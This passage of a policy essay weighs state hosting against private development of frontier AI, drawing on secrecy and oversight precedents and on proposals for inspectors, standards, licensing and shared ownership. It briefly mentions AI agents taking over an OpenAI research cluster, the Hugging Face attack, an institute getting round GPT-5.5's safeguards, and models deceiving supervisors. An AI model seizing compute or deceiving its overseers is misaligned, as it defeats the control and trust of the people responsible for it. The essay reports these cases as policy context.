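The courts have usually accepted such requests. After an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold the report to protect secret equipment on board, without looking at it. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment. President Obama's 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but an outsider can hardly enforce that rule without seeing what was classified.

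Congress is in a stronger position than a private plaintiff. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and the podcaster Wiblin suggests questions the new Congress could ask AI companies under oath, including what really happened when agents took over an OpenAI research cluster and which models the companies are training now. Hearings, unlike laws, aren't subject to President Trump's veto. But a hearing on classified work would normally be private, before the intelligence or armed services committees.

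The bulk collection of Americans' phone records shows the limits of secret oversight. The NSA began collecting records of who called whom in 2001, and a court that meets in secret approved the programme from 2006. In 2009 a judge on that court found that the agency had repeatedly broken the rules for using the records, and he restricted its access for several months. Overseers with security clearances had caught and corrected the abuse, but the public knew nothing about it, and nobody could challenge the programme as a whole because nobody could prove that the NSA had their records.

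Even members of Congress were poorly informed. In 2011 the House intelligence committee didn't share a Justice Department summary of the programme with other members before they voted to renew the law used to justify it. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew this was wrong but couldn't say so without revealing a secret. Three months later Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents that revealed the programme to the public. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it.

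Inspectors general investigate their own agencies and report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general wrote a highly critical report on the agency's secret detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The public didn't get a version with most of the important findings until 2009. A president can also remove an inspector general. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, and a judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

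An agency that hosts frontier AI might also have its own reasons to avoid bad news. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. In the mid-1960s, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory updated an accident study for the commission and found that a severe reactor accident could do much more damage than previously estimated. The commission didn't release the work until 1973, when outsiders demanded it under the Freedom of Information Act. In 1974 Congress split the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

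The Army would face a milder version of this conflict at Fort Bliss, because it would receive computing as rent and so have an interest in the tenant's success. If the Energy Department ran a national project and also judged its safety, its conflict would be closer to the Atomic Energy Commission's.

### Cleared inspectors

Supporters of state hosting can reply that private laboratories are also hard to check. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around all the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The evaluators at OpenAI in August couldn't examine the safeguards at all, because the company had excluded that question.

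A government could do better by placing its own inspectors, with security clearances, inside the site. It could let them arrive without an invitation, question any employee and stay for years. They could study the design of the models, which Anthropic withholds even from METR, and report danger to an official who can stop the work. Companies might also tell them more, because federal employees can go to prison for revealing trade secrets. The government could grant inspectors these powers at a private site by law, but on its own land it could do so sooner by writing the powers into the lease.

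Such inspectors may still be unable to tell the public what they find. In 1994 former workers at Area 51, the secret Air Force base at Groom Lake, Nevada, sued over what they said was illegal burning of toxic waste. The Environmental Protection Agency inspected the base and wrote a report. A judge ruled that the agency had to publish it unless the president granted an exemption, and President Clinton granted one. The workers' suit against the Air Force failed because the government withheld the evidence as a state secret.

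The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a better precedent. Congress created it in 1988 to monitor safety at nuclear-weapons plants, independently of the Energy Department. It keeps cleared staff at sites such as Los Alamos and publishes regular safety reports that leave out classified information. The board can recommend changes but can't order them. In 2018 the department restricted the board's access to sites and staff, and Congress had to strengthen the board's right of access the following year.

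Reporting a problem without revealing secrets may be harder in AI than at a weapons plant. An inspector can describe a leaking pipe without explaining how a bomb works. But to show convincingly that a model deceives its supervisors, an evaluator may have to reveal how the developer trained it or what it can do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges this limit for private evaluators too, and says they should share evidence and reasoned conclusions about risk without publishing everything they see.

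Secrecy would also make the inspectors' own mistakes harder to find. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results reveal little about how a model behaves outside the test. Evaluators therefore need other researchers to criticise their methods. Wijk and colleagues published enough for readers to see how much they relied on AI agents to analyse the evidence. If they had written a classified assessment, only a few cleared officials could have spotted that weakness.

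## Can the security be had without the concentration?

A government can supply vetting, intelligence and realistic attack exercises at a private site. But companies have to accept the expense and intrusion, and the government has to help without taking control in return. Some proposals call for paying companies to be secure or compelling them to be. Others call for giving officials a veto over dangerous models, spreading ownership widely, or accepting a single project and trying to restrain it.

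### Paying for security with electricity

In 2025, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed "Special Compute Zones" in the last part of its series *Compute in America*. The zones would hold clusters of at least 5 gigawatts on federal land, at retiring coal plants, or beside nuclear stations. The government would help finance power plants and speed up permits. In return, companies would commit to protecting their models from foreign states, but they would still own the chips and choose their customers.

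Like Nevo, IFP blames weak security on competition between developers. If a company gets electricity sooner by accepting strong security, being careful no longer makes it fall behind its competitors.

Faster access to power is a better inducement than cheaper power. IFP estimates that a data centre with Nvidia's H100 chips costs about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years, and that electricity accounts for about 5% of that. Halving the electricity price would save roughly $280 per chip each year, while a one-month delay in getting power wastes about $940 per chip.

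The plan's weakest assumption is that companies need the help badly enough to accept costly conditions. When IFP wrote, a 5 GW cluster would have been about 50 times the size of the largest in existence. If the 5 GW includes cooling, such a cluster would now be only about four times the size of New Carlisle, which Anthropic and Amazon built without such a zone. Growing local opposition restores some of the government's bargaining power, because neighbours have less say over federal land. Their reduced say is also a drawback of the plan, as is the public money at risk in new power plants.

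A company might also neglect its promises once the power station was running. The government would need a lease or loan that it could enforce for years, preferably through fines, since threatening to close the site would recreate the landlord's power over the tenant. The zones would keep several developers in competition, but the plan's minimum size of 5 GW requires physical concentration.

Competition doesn't always prevent a company from delaying a model to improve security. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei called this a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, objects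 that nobody outside saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is finished. But it points out that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The delay was probably real, though outsiders can't tell how much it improved security.

### Making a standard binding

A standard could cover every company, including those that would not accept a voluntary bargain. The US standards institute NIST has drafted guidance, SP 800-239, in response to the Trump administration's request for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, NIST took comments until 25 September 2026. The draft divides responsibility among data-centre operators, their tenants and the models' owners, but focuses mostly on operators. NIST wants operators to verify users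 and devices continually, guard the gateway through which requests reach a model, and have a person approve critical steps such as putting a model into service.

Private companies can ignore the guidance. NIST's publications usually become binding when other agencies write them into purchasing rules. Agencies did this with SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which federal contractors must follow.

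Purchasing rules would do little to protect frontier training. They normally cover the system that handles the government's data, so a company could build a separate, compliant system for federal customers and leave its training cluster outside the contract. They also don't bind a developer that the government refuses to buy from. The Pentagon, for example, could hardly use its contracts to improve Anthropic's security after excluding the company from them.

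A law could cover every large developer, but Congress would have to settle several matters that the NIST draft leaves open:

- **Who must comply.** Anthropic proposed thresholds in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that its rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and that also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.
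- **What they must do.** A law based on the NIST draft alone would miss many of the routes that thieves use, because the draft doesn't cover buildings, supply chains or staff.
- **Who inspects.** Inspectors would need a right to enter, to question staff and to order attack exercises. The intelligence agencies would have to help with exercises that imitate a foreign state.
- **What happens to violators.** A fine might not worry a company that expects to earn far more by finishing its model first.

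Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests the stronger penalty of stopping violators from accumulating advanced chips. The government could enforce this because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for each type of nuclear equipment under international export rules. If the world's stock of AI chips kept doubling every nine months, the share held by a developer cut off from new chips would fall to a quarter of its original level in 18 months.

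Belfield also describes a way to check for unreported training runs without reading a company's data. An auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips and learns only whether each chip is in use. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be busy with an unreported run.

These measures would leave companies in charge of their sites and models but would give an agency power over their chip supply. A president could misuse that power against a critic, as with a lease. Forethought thinks companies might be willing to meet very high standards because so much money is at stake. But they may not be able to, because no existing facility meets SL5. Requiring SL5 immediately would effectively ban frontier training, so Congress would have to start with a lower requirement and raise it as the equipment became available. Even then, the draft SL5 standard would push the most sensitive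 computing into single facilities.

### A power to block models

Security standards protect a model from theft, but they don't help if the model itself is dangerous, which is why some people want the state to take over the laboratories. With a licensing power, the government could stop a dangerous model without owning or hosting anything.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on using AI to improve AI without human involvement, and control over the industry's overall pace. Under the testing and auditing principle, quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), government agencies or licensed private organisations would test every frontier model for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other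 national-security risks. The government could then block a model's release, training or use inside the company if the danger to the public was unacceptable. Such decisions would follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

In June Amodei had asked for a narrower power. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, quotes him as wanting the release of unsafe models "blocked or reversed", an approach based on aviation safety. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) ("Anthropic wants state control of high-risk AI models") lists only four kinds of risk that would justify a block, and says he wanted guarantees against political favouritism. By November the power also covered training and internal use. The extension makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, in which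 most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. But it also lets officials intervene much earlier, when they have less evidence and the public can't see the model.

Current federal policy is much weaker. An order President Trump issued in June gives the government access to models only if developers agree and doesn't require government approval, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New Models*.

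The Commerce Department's June export order against Claude Fable 5 was in effect an improvised block. A fairer process would probably require written reasons, the same tests for every developer and a quick appeal. Officials might still need to act before a hearing if a model was about to cause serious harm. A temporary block that expired unless the agency justified it would let them do so and limit the damage from a mistaken or malicious order.

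Officials with this power could block a model but couldn't use it themselves, so the proposal gives them much less power than a national project would. They could still favour an ally by blocking only its competitors' models. Delays would also cost companies money and keep useful models from the public. A block also doesn't prevent theft, because the weights of a banned model remain on the company's servers. The June proposal therefore included security standards, regular attack exercises and prompt incident reports.

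The plan depends most on tests that can identify a dangerous model, but evaluators don't always get to test the final version properly, as happened with GPT-5.5. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports testing and risk reports but doubts that either will have much effect. He argues that a company could satisfy almost any reporting rule on paper, and that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California law and another for its own decisions.

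Congress may not pass the plan soon, although the incoming Democratic majorities have promised AI legislation. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expected the administration to veto such legislation, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

### Private companies with many owners

A government that can block models may be tempted to take over the companies that make them. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model meant to make such a takeover as difficult and costly as possible. One or more private companies would develop AGI, and people and governments around the world could buy shares in them. In an illustrative version, any single country, including a rival of the United States, could hold up to 20%.

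The companies would decide what to build and sell. The host government could still stop dangerous products, halt development until a company met security standards, and insist on vetting technical staff. But it would promise, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Wealthy and powerful shareholders would then have a personal interest in defending the companies' property rights, and rival states might prefer sharing in the profits to racing or attacking.

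Bostrom questions the assumption that a government project would represent more people. An American project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who live elsewhere. He compares the two models using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. He estimates about 0.96 for an American project in which every citizen has an equal stake, and 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership. Both distributions are extremely unequal. The comparison is also a poor guide to who would control the companies, because Bostrom allows shares with up to 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of the shares, with 1,000 votes each, and all other shares had one vote, the founders would have about 91% of the votes.

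Bostrom suggests placing data centres in several countries, as far as security allows, so that other states could seize them if the US government broke its promises. Of all the proposals, this one most directly trades security for protection against the government, because a state able to seize a data centre could also take any weights stored there. The sites would also be exposed to regional wars, as Amazon's were in the Gulf. The Army's leasing rules exclude many foreign parties, so a company with large foreign shareholders might find it harder to rent a plot on a base.

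The model's weakest assumption is that respect for property would survive once AI became decisive for national power. The courts stopped Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952, but wide ownership didn't keep President Trump out of Nvidia's board meeting in November 2026. The model also doesn't rule out private concentration. Bostrom is neutral between one company and several, and in the single-company version the government might help the leading company buy its competitors.

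### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes giving allied governments a share in a US-led public-private partnership that would carry out frontier training at heavily secured facilities. Allies and companies would join partly to get access to advanced chips. The partnership would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot succeeded, and later absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

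Belfield argues that such a project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state. Allied governments would have a reason to object if Washington tried to use the models for itself alone. Their objections would matter only if they had votes or chips of their own, since a private promise may not be kept, as Britain learned over nuclear cooperation in 1946. Forethought has since studied voting rules for such a coalition. One precedent is Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, in which members' votes depended largely on their investment in the system and their use of it.

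More members also mean more people with access to secrets. The Americans relied on British vetting of Klaus Fuchs, who turned out to be a spy, and a partnership would have to rely on vetting by many governments. Absorbing the last independent developers would also remove the competition that could expose the partnership's mistakes. A single agreement would then govern every frontier model in the alliance, and a dispute among members could stop work on all of them.

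The partnership depends on frontier training still needing enormous, visible clusters. Belfield expected training to cost more than almost any company could pay, and acknowledged that the case for the partnership would weaken if larger models stopped improving reliably or distributed training advanced. Since he wrote, costs have risen, but companies can also raise more money. Distributed training has improved, though not enough to replace large clusters. The pilot is the least risky part of the plan, because it could test shared vetting and security before anyone had to give up an independent project.

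### Safeguards inside a single project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to reduce the danger if the American government centralises AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to reject proposals to train a new model or expand what a model may do. A risk-monitoring team, separate from the staff who manage the risks, would estimate the chance of catastrophe at every checkpoint. Internal auditors would examine how well the project handled those risks, in addition to the usual government oversight.

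Technical teams would report regularly, such as every quarter, and also whenever training grew by a set amount or a model showed a listed dangerous ability. The reports would go to the board, the auditors, the risk monitors and officials chosen by the executive. For emergencies she suggests a channel like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

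Staff could contest a safety decision through a representative who kept their names secret, and the process would have to resolve the dispute as well as record it. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. A separate division would plan for stolen weights, military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power.

Separating these duties is better than letting a project judge its own safety. Bostrom notes that during the Manhattan Project, only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the work, and Vice President Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. A board with powers set by Congress would give legislators a formal role from the start.

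Most of these safeguards would sit inside the organisation they were meant to restrain. If its leaders or the president attempted a takeover, they could dismiss the auditors, ignore the response plan or replace the board. The weakest assumption is that people with binding authority on paper would keep it in a crisis. Outside control over something the project needed, such as funding, chips or keys to the weights, would make the safeguards harder to bypass. But it would slow development and let more people know the project's secrets. Separate safety teams also wouldn't stop a fire or a missile from disabling the site.

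### Are written checks easier to abandon?

Forethought objects that checks on a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to reverse. Events in 2025 give the objection some support. President Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules for AI developers, dismissed inspectors general and left the Tennessee Valley Authority's board with too few members.

Other written checks, such as merit review for the Energy Department's research computers and the nuclear safety board's right to visit weapons sites, have lasted much longer. Merit review has organised users who want it to continue, and the nuclear board had defenders in Congress. A check on a single AI project might survive for similar reasons, but its defenders would have to know if the project was ignoring the check.

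Competition protects access well, as both disputes over Claude showed. But it didn't ensure that companies kept their promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Most customers never see an evaluator's report or the defences around the weights, so they are unlikely to switch providers over either.

Competition also depends partly on government policy. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a government might use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts. A president who could do this could remove competitors as well as rules. But closing a company would be more visible than ignoring an internal audit, and its owners would have lawyers and money to fight back.

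The objection is therefore strong where the danger is withheld access or a seizure of power, but it is a weak argument for leaving security to the market. It also leaves out how hard each change is to undo. Congress can restore a cancelled rule in a later session, but once the government has merged the laboratories' staff, chips and weights, restoring independent competitors could take years. Keeping several companies under a binding security law would preserve both kinds of protection, provided the enforcing agency couldn't easily punish one of them for its politics.

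### The five arrangements compared

Most of these proposals would improve privately run sites. The compute zones would put some of these sites on federal land, while Belfield's completed partnership and the project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes come closest to a national project. The table compares each arrangement with today's private clusters. "Supported" means a law, a court ruling or a recorded event bears on the claim, in some cases from a comparable programme outside AI. "Argued" means the claim rests on reasoning or on figures invented for illustration. "Unknown" means the evidence doesn't settle even the direction of the effect.

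| Arrangement | Theft | Attack | Failure of one site | Access | Executive power | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private site under a security standard | Harder if inspectors enforce the standard (argued) | Private ownership doesn't prevent strikes (supported) | Worse if SL5 keeps training in one building (argued) | Customers can switch developers (supported) | Officials can still use contracts and export orders (supported) | Evaluators enter on the company's terms unless a law gives them rights (supported) |
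| Private site on leased federal land | Physical entry is harder, remote theft much the same (argued) | More exposed if it shares buildings or power with the base (argued) | Same as a private campus of equal size (argued) | Depends on lease terms still under negotiation (unknown) | The Army can revoke a lease and bar staff (supported) | Mostly unchanged, though some state laws may not apply (argued) |
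| Government-owned site with a contractor as operator | Known breaches, but no failure rate to compare (unknown) | Military use makes it a lawful target (supported) | Fires still happen, and funding can lapse (supported) | Open or closed, depending on the law (supported) | Officials direct the work and can classify it more easily (argued) | Classification can keep evidence from courts and the public (supported) |
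| Several state sites with different operators | More places to steal from if each holds the weights (argued) | No single strike removes everything (argued) | Smaller loss, unless a shared cause stops every site (argued) | Depends on whether one agency approves all users (unknown) | Less than in a national project if operators are truly independent (argued) | Depends on secrecy and who appoints the inspectors (unknown) |
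| National project | Stronger defences, but also stronger attacks (unknown) | A bid for dominance gives rivals more reason to attack (argued) | One authority's mistake could stop every site (argued) | A few officials could withhold every frontier model (argued) | The largest increase of the five (argued) | Few outsiders knew of the Manhattan Project (supported) |
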